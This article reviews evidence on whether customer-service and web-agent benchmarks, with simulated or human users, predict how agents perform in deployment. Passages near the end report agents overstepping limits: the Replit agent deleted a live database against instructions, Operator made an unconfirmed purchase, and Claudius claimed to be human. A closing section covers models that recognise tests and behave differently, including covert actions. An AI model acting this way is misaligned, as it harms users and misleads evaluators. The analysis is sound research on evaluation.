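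GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time on the 18 tasks with US participants, compared with 50% with simulated users. The simulated figure is 50% because Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from zero to five successes in five simulated runs. When they repeated the simulated runs with small changes to the customer's prompt, the average varied from 46.7% to 55.6%. The overall difference between people and simulated users is therefore too small to mean much.

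The differences at each level were larger. Seshadri and colleagues took the gap between the two success rates at each level, ignored its sign, and averaged the gaps. The result for US participants was 15.1 points. (They call this measure the expected calibration error, or ECE, although it has nothing to do with the confidence an agent states.)

### Recovery on the hardest tasks

On the three tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On the three that had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

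Chance alone would produce much of the recovery on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). A set of tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times will therefore include some that it can sometimes solve, and the success rate on the set will rise on a repeat, whoever plays the customer. If all true success rates from 0% to 100% were equally common, tasks with no successes in five runs would average about 14% on later runs, nearly half of the observed 30.8%. The rest may be a real advantage of human customers, but it comes from only three tasks.

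Chance can also make simulated success rates too high. On the same assumption, the success rate on tasks with five successes in five runs should fall to about 86%, which would explain part of why simulation seems to overestimate success on easy tasks. Chance would hardly change the rates at the middle levels, so the drop from 60% to 39.0% is better evidence of a real difference, though it also comes from three tasks.

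Another experiment in the study has the same problem. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases and reran the 18 tasks. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which they take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But if true success rates are evenly spread, five new runs with an unchanged prompt should also move about 11 of the 18. A cleaner design would use one set of simulated runs to choose the tasks and a second set to compare with people.

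### Dialect and age

The agent served some groups of customers much worse than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White US participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and Black US participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table gives the agent's success rate with each group, in percent.

| Age | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
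| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 |
| All | 50.6 | 39.4 |

The 11-point overall difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The 19-point gap among the oldest participants is less certain because the AAVE group at that age had only 22 people. Success rates with young participants in India (46.2%), Kenya (43.5%) and Nigeria (43.7%) did not differ significantly.

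The cause of the dialect gap is unclear. The agent called the right tool with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for the other US group, so it may have misunderstood AAVE speakers more often. But the two groups wrote messages of similar length and were about equally polite. Participants reported their own dialect, and the study's recruitment tied dialect to race, so the results can't separate the effect of wording from other differences between the groups.

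A benchmark with one simulated customer produces one success rate, which can't reveal a gap like this. Describing the customer differently doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the mismatch with Indian participants shrank by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the mismatch by 8.6 points. Both figures include noise from sorting the tasks into new difficulty levels.

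The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. A shop's agent should be able to handle some of the human errors, such as misunderstanding a question. Others were lapses in following the script, which real customers don't have. The success rate with people is therefore probably lower than it would be if they had been making their own requests.

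### The same tasks with 451 people and 31 models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026), by Xuhui Zhou, Weiwei Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, covered more tasks and many more simulated users, but only one country. The researchers recruited 451 US adults and collected three conversations for each of τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks, 495 in all, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

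GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing customers, and it reached 77.8% with the most helpful simulated customer. This 14-point difference on 165 tasks is well beyond random variation, but it is the largest difference among many comparisons, so it shouldn't be used as a standard correction for τ-bench scores.

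Simulated customers can also make the tasks too hard. Four of the 31 models were trained to imitate users or human conversation, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor instruction following rather than their realism. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

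### How simulated customers behave differently

Zhou and colleagues compared the behavior of human and simulated customers in four areas. In communication style, people were terser and less polite. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and 15.3% contained a polite phrase, compared with 49.0%. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and zip code, and the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the details in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three messages, while the person took eight.

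Simulated customers also volunteer more information than real people do. Many supply their name, email address and order number at the start, so the agent rarely has to work out what is missing. The simulator UserLM-8B gave 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

The third area is how customers express doubt and ask for clarification. GPT-4o sounded uncertain in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. In a task about exchanging a luggage set, it expressed worry about bad luck and wrote that it was crossing its fingers, while the participant simply asked whether the exchange was possible. UserLM-8B, by contrast, sounded certain ten times as often as people did.

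Finally, people react differently from simulated users when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation, and the participant became blunt, repeating "Wrong reservation" without explaining further. When GPT-4o, as the simulated user, was told that its reservation didn't match the trip it had described, it apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The agent had less to correct because the simulated user went along with the mistake.

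The evidence for this fourth difference is the weakest. The researchers identified behavior by matching words, and they counted "instead" as a sign that the customer was trying another approach. But a customer who asks for a red suitcase instead of a black one may not be reacting to any error. The counts also cover all of the customer's messages, including those sent before anything went wrong.

### The User-Sim Index

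To compare simulated users with people on a single scale, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index (USI). It starts with a match score for each behavior:

match = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of the two rates)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so its match score for politeness is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Averaging the scores within each of the four areas gives D1 to D4. The index then adds two other parts:

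USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

Here ECE is the average gap in the agent's success rate across difficulty levels, as a fraction. Zhou and colleagues set a task's difficulty from its average over all the simulated users, which largely avoids the selection problem in the earlier study. Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match participants' survey ratings.

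Comparing one group of human participants with another gave a score of 92.7, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not consistently better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The index is a poor guide for someone who mainly wants an accurate success rate, because only one of its six parts measures that accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 25th of the 31 models with a USI of 61.9, but its ECE was 0.086, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher USI, 73.5, but its ECE was twice as high, at 0.172. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting behavior, outcomes and ratings separately.

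The index also compares averages, which can hide a lack of variety. If half of real customers are terse and half are chatty, a model that plays every customer as moderately talkative could match the average message length without resembling either group.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and expressions of emotion became rarer. The USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They describe this as a small first attempt, and it leaves open whether a better prompt would work.

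### When the customer and the score disagree

After each conversation, participants reported whether the agent had completed their task. They were about as likely to report success when the conversation had failed τ-bench's check (70.6%) as when it had passed (67%). They judged the remaining 33% of passing conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency and overall performance also hardly differed between the two groups.

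This problem is separate from the gap between people and simulated users, because the 63.6% and 77.8% success rates both come from the automatic check.

Participants couldn't see the domain policy or the database, so they might be satisfied with a run that rightly fails the check. For example, the agent might grant a forbidden refund, or charge the wrong card without the participant noticing. A participant's report can also disagree with the check when the participant departs from the script. If a participant is meant to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat but forgets the thermostat, and the agent exchanges the keyboard correctly, the participant will probably report success, but the run will fail.

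In other cases, the check is wrong, because Zhou and colleagues used τ-bench's original tasks, including the faulty ones already listed in Amazon's audit.

Participants and the check may disagree about the passed conversations partly because of the survey's wording. Participants could answer that the task had failed because of a policy that the agent clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with this answer passed the check. In those that passed, the customer didn't get what they wanted, but the agent was right to refuse. If the 33% includes such answers, the participants and the check could both be correct. Other participants may have noticed real faults that the check ignores, such as an unclear explanation.

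The percentages can't show how often each side was right. To find out, a reviewer would have to read each conversation alongside the policy, the database and the participant's script. A language model's opinion is not a good substitute for the participant's. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

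### Why the two studies report different success rates

The main differences between the studies are in the table.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 115 retail, 50 airline |
| Participants | About 340 in four countries | 451 in the United States |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US only) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50.0% | Up to 77.8% |

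GPT-5.2 is a newer and stronger agent, which probably explains much of the difference. The choice of tasks also matters, because Seshadri and colleagues included equal numbers of tasks that always failed and tasks that always succeeded in simulation, which made their set harder than the full retail set. GPT-4o averaged 67.8% on the full set when it also simulated the customer.

The studies also treated careless participants differently. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 discard conversations in which the participant played the role badly or rushed the survey. One of the researchers labeled 51 conversations by hand and found that 34 of the 36 GPT-5 had accepted were good, but that it had also rejected six good ones. Seshadri and colleagues counted many failures even though they blamed them on the participant. Screening probably raised the human success rate in Zhou and colleagues' study, so the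 gap between people and simulated users might have been wider without it.

Neither study establishes how much error a simulated user typically causes, because the amount varies with the simulated user and probably with the agent.

### Attempts to build a better simulated customer

Much later work has reused the Carnegie Mellon conversations. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) used them to create more varied simulated customers. Their method, Persona Policies, uses a program to generate several personalities for each task and a language model to revise that program repeatedly. It keeps a revision if the resulting customers resemble real ones and cover more of the range of human behavior. Human judges judged these simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard ones.

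Chopra and colleagues also ran new conversations with people. Agents trained against the more varied simulated customers had 23% higher task success with real users than the default baselines. This is good evidence that realistic simulated customers are useful for training.

The same customers seem less useful for measurement. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested several methods against 483 of the Carnegie Mellon conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. Their own method, CUE, turns the style of a recorded conversation into written instructions for a simulated user. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's success rate under each method differed from its rate with real people, with three different models playing the customer.

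| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added personality | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| Persona Policies | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

Persona Policies made the estimate worse with all three models. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a persona can make a simulated customer sound more human while also changing how cooperative the customer is or how hard the task is. A customer who withholds information may be good practice for an agent but harder to serve than the average person. CUE, which was designed to match real outcomes, clearly improved on the plain simulated user's estimate with only one of the three models.

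Training a model to play customers may work better than prompting. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained small models at Meta on human conversations, including some in which users had recorded their private thoughts. They then rewarded the models for 13 behaviors common among real users, such as withholding some of their requirements. On τ-bench, the larger model's ECE was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.081 between groups of people.

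This result needs checking because the comparison may mix two agents. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three leading models as customers and 63.6% of the time with people. But the 63.6% comes from the Carnegie Mellon study, where the agent was GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.5 was the agent only in the simulated runs, some of the roughly 20-point gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers. The trained model's low error would then be less impressive, because a simulated customer that is harder to serve than real people could offset the newer agent's advantage.

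Other trained models sound more like people but still don't match them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found that a model trained on human conversations matched people's message lengths, typing errors and sentiment better than models told to play a role. They also had 283 people test the assistants they had trained. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (October 2026) introduced UserLM-2.0, which still trailed real conversations by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on coverage of the task. A hundred valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol, probably in part because so few of the larger model's conversations sounded natural enough to count.

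*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) varies the customer's emotions while keeping the task and the conditions for success fixed, so it can show whether an agent copes with an angry customer. To forecast the agent's performance in a real shop, someone would also need to know what share of the shop's customers are angry.

### A smaller check with people

For someone choosing between agents, the ranking matters more than the exact scores. If simulated customers raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the best agent would still come first. But an agent that handles terse or confused customers badly could gain more than the others from easy simulated customers, which could change the ranking.

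Neither human study can rule this out, because each tested people with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues did repeat part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulated users stayed largely the same. That supports their ranking of simulated users but not a ranking of agents. Kantharuban and Mueller call for human studies with several agents to answer the question. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026) includes a related test of whether simulated conversations reproduce a known ranking of agents.

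Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. The smaller set should cover every domain and include easier and harder tasks, and researchers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold with real people. Agreement among several simulated users gives some assurance that a result doesn't depend on one model, but they may all be too cooperative. Researchers should also test a simulated user on different human conversations from those they used to improve it. This will be difficult while so many projects rely on the same 495 conversations with GPT-5.2.

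Even the smaller check needs many people. For an agent that succeeds about 70% of the time, 100 human conversations on different tasks give a margin of error of about 9 points, enough to detect a simulation that inflates the success rate by 14 points. The margin for the difference between two such agents is about 13 points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take around 650 conversations per agent, or somewhat fewer if both agents face the same tasks. A check of this size can therefore expose a badly misleading simulation, but it can't rank closely matched agents.

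The choice of participants matters as much as their number. A test with a hundred young speakers of Standard American English could confirm a simulated score that is far too high for older AAVE speakers. Seshadri and colleagues recommend checking simulated results against people from varied backgrounds where possible. A company could start with the groups among its own customers.

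## Evidence from live systems and deployed agents

The people who replaced τ-bench's simulated customers were still acting out a script. To learn whether a benchmark predicts how agents perform in real use, researchers have to test several agents on it and compare their scores with the same agents' results in deployment. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) uses "predictive validity" to mean the correlation between agents' ranks inside and outside a benchmark. The size of the difference between benchmark scores and real performance also matters, because a company has to decide whether the best agent is good enough to deploy.

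Only two published studies seem to have compared customer service agents' scores in simulation with their results in live use. Both come from companies that tested their own agents in 2026, and each compares just four versions. Neither used τ-bench, and no published study seems to have made the same comparison for GAIA or τ-bench.

Even new tasks of the same kind can change a ranking. Patel and colleagues describe an industrial maintenance contest with 149 teams that used both public and hidden tasks. Among 20 teams in the planning track, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69, and the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. Among 13 teams in the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, so the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. Thirteen teams are too few to be sure of this, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45.

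### Four versions of a bank's agent

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) studied an agent at the bank Nubank that helps customers whose cards have not arrived. For each of four versions that had served real customers, the researchers took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones with Snowglobe, a product of the company Guardrails AI, which co-wrote the study. GPT-4.1 mini judged both sets on the same five criteria, such as whether the agent checked the delivery data.

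The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of four versions would do at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer without Snowglobe's planning software, ranked the version with the best real score last.

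The simulated and real failure scores differed by up to 12 points. The judge also adds some uncertainty. In an earlier Nubank study, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini agreed with human labels in 73% to 89% of cases, depending on the criterion. If the judge makes the same mistakes on real and simulated conversations, the two sets of scores will be closer than they should be.

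The simulated customers were also much wordier than real ones. In 89% of real conversations, the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Seven specialists correctly classified 77 of 100 transcripts as real or simulated.

Nubank then used simulation to develop a successor that handles a wider range of card problems. Three of its four revisions made more unnecessary transfers to human staff than the first version, which Nubank found without involving any customers. The fourth revision reduced the failure rate from 22.4% to 16.0%. In a live test, the new agent raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human support by 4.9 percentage points, and satisfaction rose sharply.

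The simulation compared versions of the new agent with each other, while the live test compared the new agent with the old one, so the live test does not confirm the improvement measured in simulation. Nubank also ran live tests only on candidates that had done well in simulation, so we can't tell from the results how many good candidates Nubank rejected. Alcobaça and colleagues recommend using simulation only to screen candidates and live tests to settle smaller differences, and their evidence supports this limited use.

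The earlier Nubank study also compared two versions of an agent, one with GPT-5 and one with GPT-4.1. The GPT-5 version did better on most of the offline criteria, though its answers were wordier, and it also had better results with customers. According to the study, live measures need careful reading too, because a company can raise satisfaction with its agent by transferring the difficult cases to people.

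### Offline scores and live results at T-Tech

The second comparison, in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. The company T-Tech wanted an agent to answer questions about a referral program. The offline test used 500 past conversations that the existing bot had failed to handle. The test had no simulated customer, so each agent only had to respond to the customer's latest message.

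T-Tech then ran a nine-day live trial in which it randomly divided 19,118 customers among the old bot and four new agents. One agent used GPT-5.5, and another was a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-5.5's answers. The other two were versions of the smaller model trained with rewards, and one version's rewards also favored answers that resembled those of human staff. The table gives the results in percent.

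| Agent | Offline: answers with unsupported claims or broken rules | Offline: addressed the customer's need | Live: closed without human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5 | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| Reward-trained, final version | 8.6 | 71.5 | 84.4 |
| Imitation-trained | 13.6 | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| Reward-trained, human style | 23.5 | 72.4 | 78.6 |

Neither offline measure gives the same ranking as the live trial. The final version was the worst at addressing the customer's need in the offline test, yet it finished within a point of GPT-5.5 in the live trial. A third measure, in which a language model compared answers with templates based on human replies, was misleading. The human-style version beat the final version in 74% of the comparisons that were not ties, but with real customers the human-style version closed 5.8 percentage points fewer conversations without human staff, with a margin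 of error of less than 2 points.

The offline test was more useful for finding the agent that made the fewest serious mistakes. The final version produced the fewest unsupported claims offline, and reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of its live conversations, compared with 2.8% and 3.1% for the two other trained agents.

A conversation can close because a frustrated customer leaves with the problem unsolved, so T-Tech also tracked repeat contacts in a later test of the final version. In that test, 28.9% of customers returned within 48 hours, compared with 34.1% for the old bot, so the higher closure rate probably did not come from customers giving up. The final version closed 80.8% of conversations without human staff, down from 84.4% in the first trial. The field results that benchmarks are supposed to predict can therefore shift by several points within one company.

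Research on recommendation systems offers examples of fuller validation. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated results with 55 past live tests, far more than the handful available for service agents. *UserArena* (2026) measures how closely simulators reproduce the result of a past live test, in which a shop changed how it ranked products and this altered how often customers clicked. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the change in clicks, four others reproduced between 2% and 30%, and two general-purpose models overestimated it. These simulated users only browse and click, so the results don't transfer directly to agents that hold conversations and issue refunds.

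### A vending business in simulation and in an office

Some experiments have had agents run both a simulated business and a real one of the same kind. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine. Each step is easy, but performance often deteriorates over a long run. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a later version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year, and another has several agents compete, each running its own machine.

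In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The confusion about its identity resembles the loss of coherence that Vending-Bench was designed to detect. But Vending-Bench does not test whether customers can talk an agent into unprofitable discounts, because its customers cannot ask for them and an economic formula determines how much the machine sells.

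For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and added an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash to set goals and approve strategies. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half and the shop began to make money, but it describes the results as mixed. Because the model and the organization changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

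Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Andon Labs and Anthropic also installed a machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where people quickly manipulated the agent. Journalists and employees of an AI company have more reason than most shoppers to test an AI shopkeeper's limits. Their behavior shows that the agent can be manipulated, but it probably overstates how often ordinary customers would do so.

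In April 2026, Andon Labs opened an experimental AI-run store in San Francisco. By June, Andon Labs' projects had grown to include stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Such projects can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate, but they give little idea of how often those failures occur, because nobody can reset a real shop and run the same month repeatedly.

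### Web agents on copied and live sites

Researchers can test web agents on saved pages, working copies of websites or the live web. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, argues for the live web. Saved pages don't let an agent explore freely, and working copies cover few sites because modern websites are hard to reproduce in full. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live sites.

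Even on live websites, the choice of tasks can distort a benchmark's score as much as an artificial environment does. WebVoyager uses only 15 live sites, and a simple agent that relied on web search solved 51% of its tasks. Many of those tasks evidently did not require the agent to navigate a site.

In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues ran 22 tests on Online-Mind2Web, combining 12 models with two scaffolds. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold had the best result, scoring 42.3% at a cost of $171. Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40.0% and cost $1,577, about nine times as much. The margin of error for 300 tasks is nearly 6 points, so the two success rates are not clearly different. The scores are now too old to show what current agents can do.

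Scores on live sites can also be too low. If bot detection had blocked 38% of the tasks in 2025, as *WebHarbor* later reported, even a perfect agent could have scored only about 62%. These failures should count in a forecast of real use, because a user whose agent can't get into a site gets no help, but not in a comparison of how well two models navigate.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) uses working copies of websites because its tasks include collecting large amounts of information, such as product listings and review counts, which change too often on live sites to have a stable answer key. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports that research has nonetheless shifted toward live sites, although benchmarks there still cover a limited range of sites and user requests.

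These studies can't show how many points a copied site adds to an agent's score, because their tasks differ as well as their sites. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks on both the original site and a copy during the same week. *SimVerity* (2026) describes a similar test for smart homes, comparing a simulator's verdicts on 240 plans with what happened on physical devices.

For all 240 plans, the simulator was wrong about whether the commands had completed. It was wrong about the devices' observable behavior for 42 plans and their reported state for 20, but never about their final settled state. The devices probably did what the simulator predicted, but later than simulated. The simulation's accuracy therefore depends on whether a user needs only the final state to be correct or also the steps and timing leading to it.

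### How companies test the agents they deploy

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines a survey of practitioners with case studies of 20 teams. The survey received 306 responses, 86 of them about deployed systems. Fifteen of the teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied instead on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. The other five built their own sets, four of them from material such as logs and support tickets, so none of the 20 teams relied mainly on a public benchmark.

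Many teams also lacked a point of comparison. Only 39% of the survey respondents compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human workers, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Without a baseline, a team can't tell whether an agent that completes 80% of its tasks is better or worse than what it replaced.

Most deployed agents had limited autonomy. About 68% took no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on human evaluation. τ-bench and GAIA leave out this supervision. With it, a lower pass^k can be acceptable if staff catch the errors.

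The study provides much more information about the people who build agents than about the people who use them. It also focuses on systems already in use, so it includes little about projects that companies abandoned, perhaps because the agents were unreliable. The responses date from 2025 or earlier, and teams may since have given their agents more freedom.

Later accounts from individual companies describe releasing agents in stages. Nubank gives a new version 1% to 5% of customer traffic at first and monitors satisfaction, errors and transfers to human staff. *CARE* (2026) describes a process for customer service agents in several countries. Developers first run a candidate model on a simulated test built from the current policies. They then inspect the records of its runs, compare it with the existing model on live traffic and seek human approval. Both companies use simulation to choose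 which agents get a live trial, not to decide which ones to adopt.

*AlphaEval* (2026) turns companies' production requirements into benchmark tasks. The best system in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in the Codex scaffold. Average scores also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. The tasks should be closer to real work than invented ones, but the scores are still test results and don't show how the same systems performed at those companies.

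### Whether reliability metrics could have predicted three public failures

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given warning of three well-known failures. In July 2025, the Replit agent deleted a live database against instructions. Some months earlier, a *Washington Post* columnist asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without getting confirmation. In 2024, a New York City chatbot told landlords that they didn't have to accept housing vouchers, which was illegal advice. It also gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked the same question.

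The researchers match each failure to two metrics. For Replit, they choose harm severity and robustness to rewording, since a test could vary the instruction's wording and the surrounding task to see whether the agent still obeyed. For Operator, they choose compliance with rules and the consistency of its steps, and for the chatbot, calibration and outcome consistency. They conclude that systematic testing could have identified each weakness before release.

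The argument is most convincing for Operator. Shopping tasks in which the user asks for information but not a purchase would probably have exposed the problem if it happened often. But an ordinary final-state check would also have exposed it, because the purchase would have changed the simulated shop's records. The case is therefore better evidence for testing the right situation than for adding a new metric.

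Failures like the database deletion at Replit may be too rare for a benchmark to catch reliably. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of 1,000, a test with 130 runs (26 tasks, five runs each) has an 88% chance of missing it. The test also needs a database the agent can delete and an instruction to leave it alone. A model with low harm scores on airline bookings might still cause harm when working with a company's code.

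Outcome consistency, one of the metrics chosen for the chatbot, would not have worked as described. It ignores what the answers were, so ten wrong answers would have given the chatbot a perfect score on that question. A measure of how much the answers differed or an ordinary accuracy test with questions about housing law could have detected the problem.

Matching metrics to failures after the event is also weak evidence, because researchers with twelve metrics to choose from can find a plausible match for almost any failure. Rabanser and colleagues did not test the three agents before the incidents, so nobody knows whether the scores would have been low enough to stop a release. The comparison also leaves out agents that caused no incidents. If most of those had equally poor scores, the metrics would have raised too many false alarms to be useful.

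A prediction would be much better evidence. Researchers could score a group of agents before release, publish a threshold, and later compare the number of incidents among agents that scored above and below it. They would have to adjust for usage, since an agent with a million users will have more incidents than an equally reliable one with a thousand. Until someone does this, the mapping is best treated as a set of hypotheses to test.

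### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently in a benchmark because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. τ-bench contains obvious clues, such as a fictional airline where every conversation takes place on the same afternoon in 2024.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses two methods to measure a model's awareness of being tested. One is to search the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested, which misses models that recognize a test without mentioning it. The other is to ask the model to distinguish records of tests from records of real use, which measures an ability the model may not use unless asked.

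These limitations make it hard to estimate how often agents recognize tests in practice, and there seems to be no reliable general figure. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) notes that awareness varies from prompt to prompt. It also cites earlier evidence that leading models, when asked, can distinguish tests from real use with accuracy well above chance.

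The evidence in that review suggests that awareness of being tested affects models' conduct more than their performance on ordinary tasks. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that similar changes altered how often models took covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention being tested often behave more safely. This last result is only a correlation, and an extreme scenario might cause both the suspicion and the safer behavior.

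For service benchmarks, this implies that the problem probably has little effect on the success rate for routine bookings but is more likely to affect the rate of rule violations. For example, an agent might refuse a pleading customer in a test but give in to a real one. This is a conjecture, because the experiments mostly concern high-stakes scenarios rather than refunds, and another study in the review found that the direction of the effect differs between models.

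The AI Security Institute divides the clues that a model is being tested into those in the task and those in the environment. An unusually dangerous task may look like a test to a model, however realistic the software is. Refund requests are ordinary, so most clues in a customer service benchmark probably come from the environment, where developers can do more to remove them. For example, they can replace invented data with records of real use.

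### Tests built from usage records

Records of real conversations preserve how customers write and what problems they bring. Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to build tests around their own circumstances and data. These records are the obvious source for such tests, but turning them into a benchmark is harder than it looks.

Human replies are not a reliable answer key for testing agents. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims made by T-Tech's support staff and could fully verify only 74.8% of them from the documents and customer records available to the agent. Many of the remaining claims may have been true, because staff could see information that the agent could not. A test that gave the agent credit for repeating those claims would reward it for making unsupported statements.

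A recorded customer also can't respond to a new question. If the old agent asked for an order number and the new one asks for an email address, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. T-Tech avoided this problem by testing one reply at a time, which gives little evidence of whether an agent can keep track of a long request. Nubank used past conversations to set up simulated customers who could respond, but this brought back the differences between simulated and real people.

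The choice of records affects the score too. T-Tech tested its agents only on conversations that the old bot had failed to handle, which were probably harder than average. At the company behind *CARE*, one type of request made up 37.8% of conversations in an early sample. A test that follows this mix will forecast overall performance better but may contain too few rare requests to reveal faults in handling them, so a company may need a separate test to find those faults.

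Someone also has to decide which recorded conversations went wrong. In *CARE*, one model looks for evidence of failure in the dialogue, the tool results and the rules in force at the time, and an independent reviewer then challenges its findings. Low satisfaction, a long conversation or a request for human help is not enough to prove failure. The process also separates failures caused by the agent from those caused by faulty tools or instructions, and keeps the failures used for training out of the tests. Language models still do much of this work, so their errors can end up in the tests.

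Running a benchmark repeatedly can be expensive. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Using 574 past runs of the agent's benchmark, they found that 200 of its roughly 520 questions, chosen according to the agent's earlier answers, could estimate the full score to within about 1 point on average. The team instead adopted a fixed selection of questions because it was simpler to operate. The method estimates only the full benchmark score, not whether users found the agent's analyses correct.

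Privacy makes these tests hard for outsiders to check. Nubank removes or replaces identifying details before using customer conversations, but even altered records may be too sensitive to publish. A company that builds a test from private records therefore has to find the test's errors itself or give trusted reviewers access.
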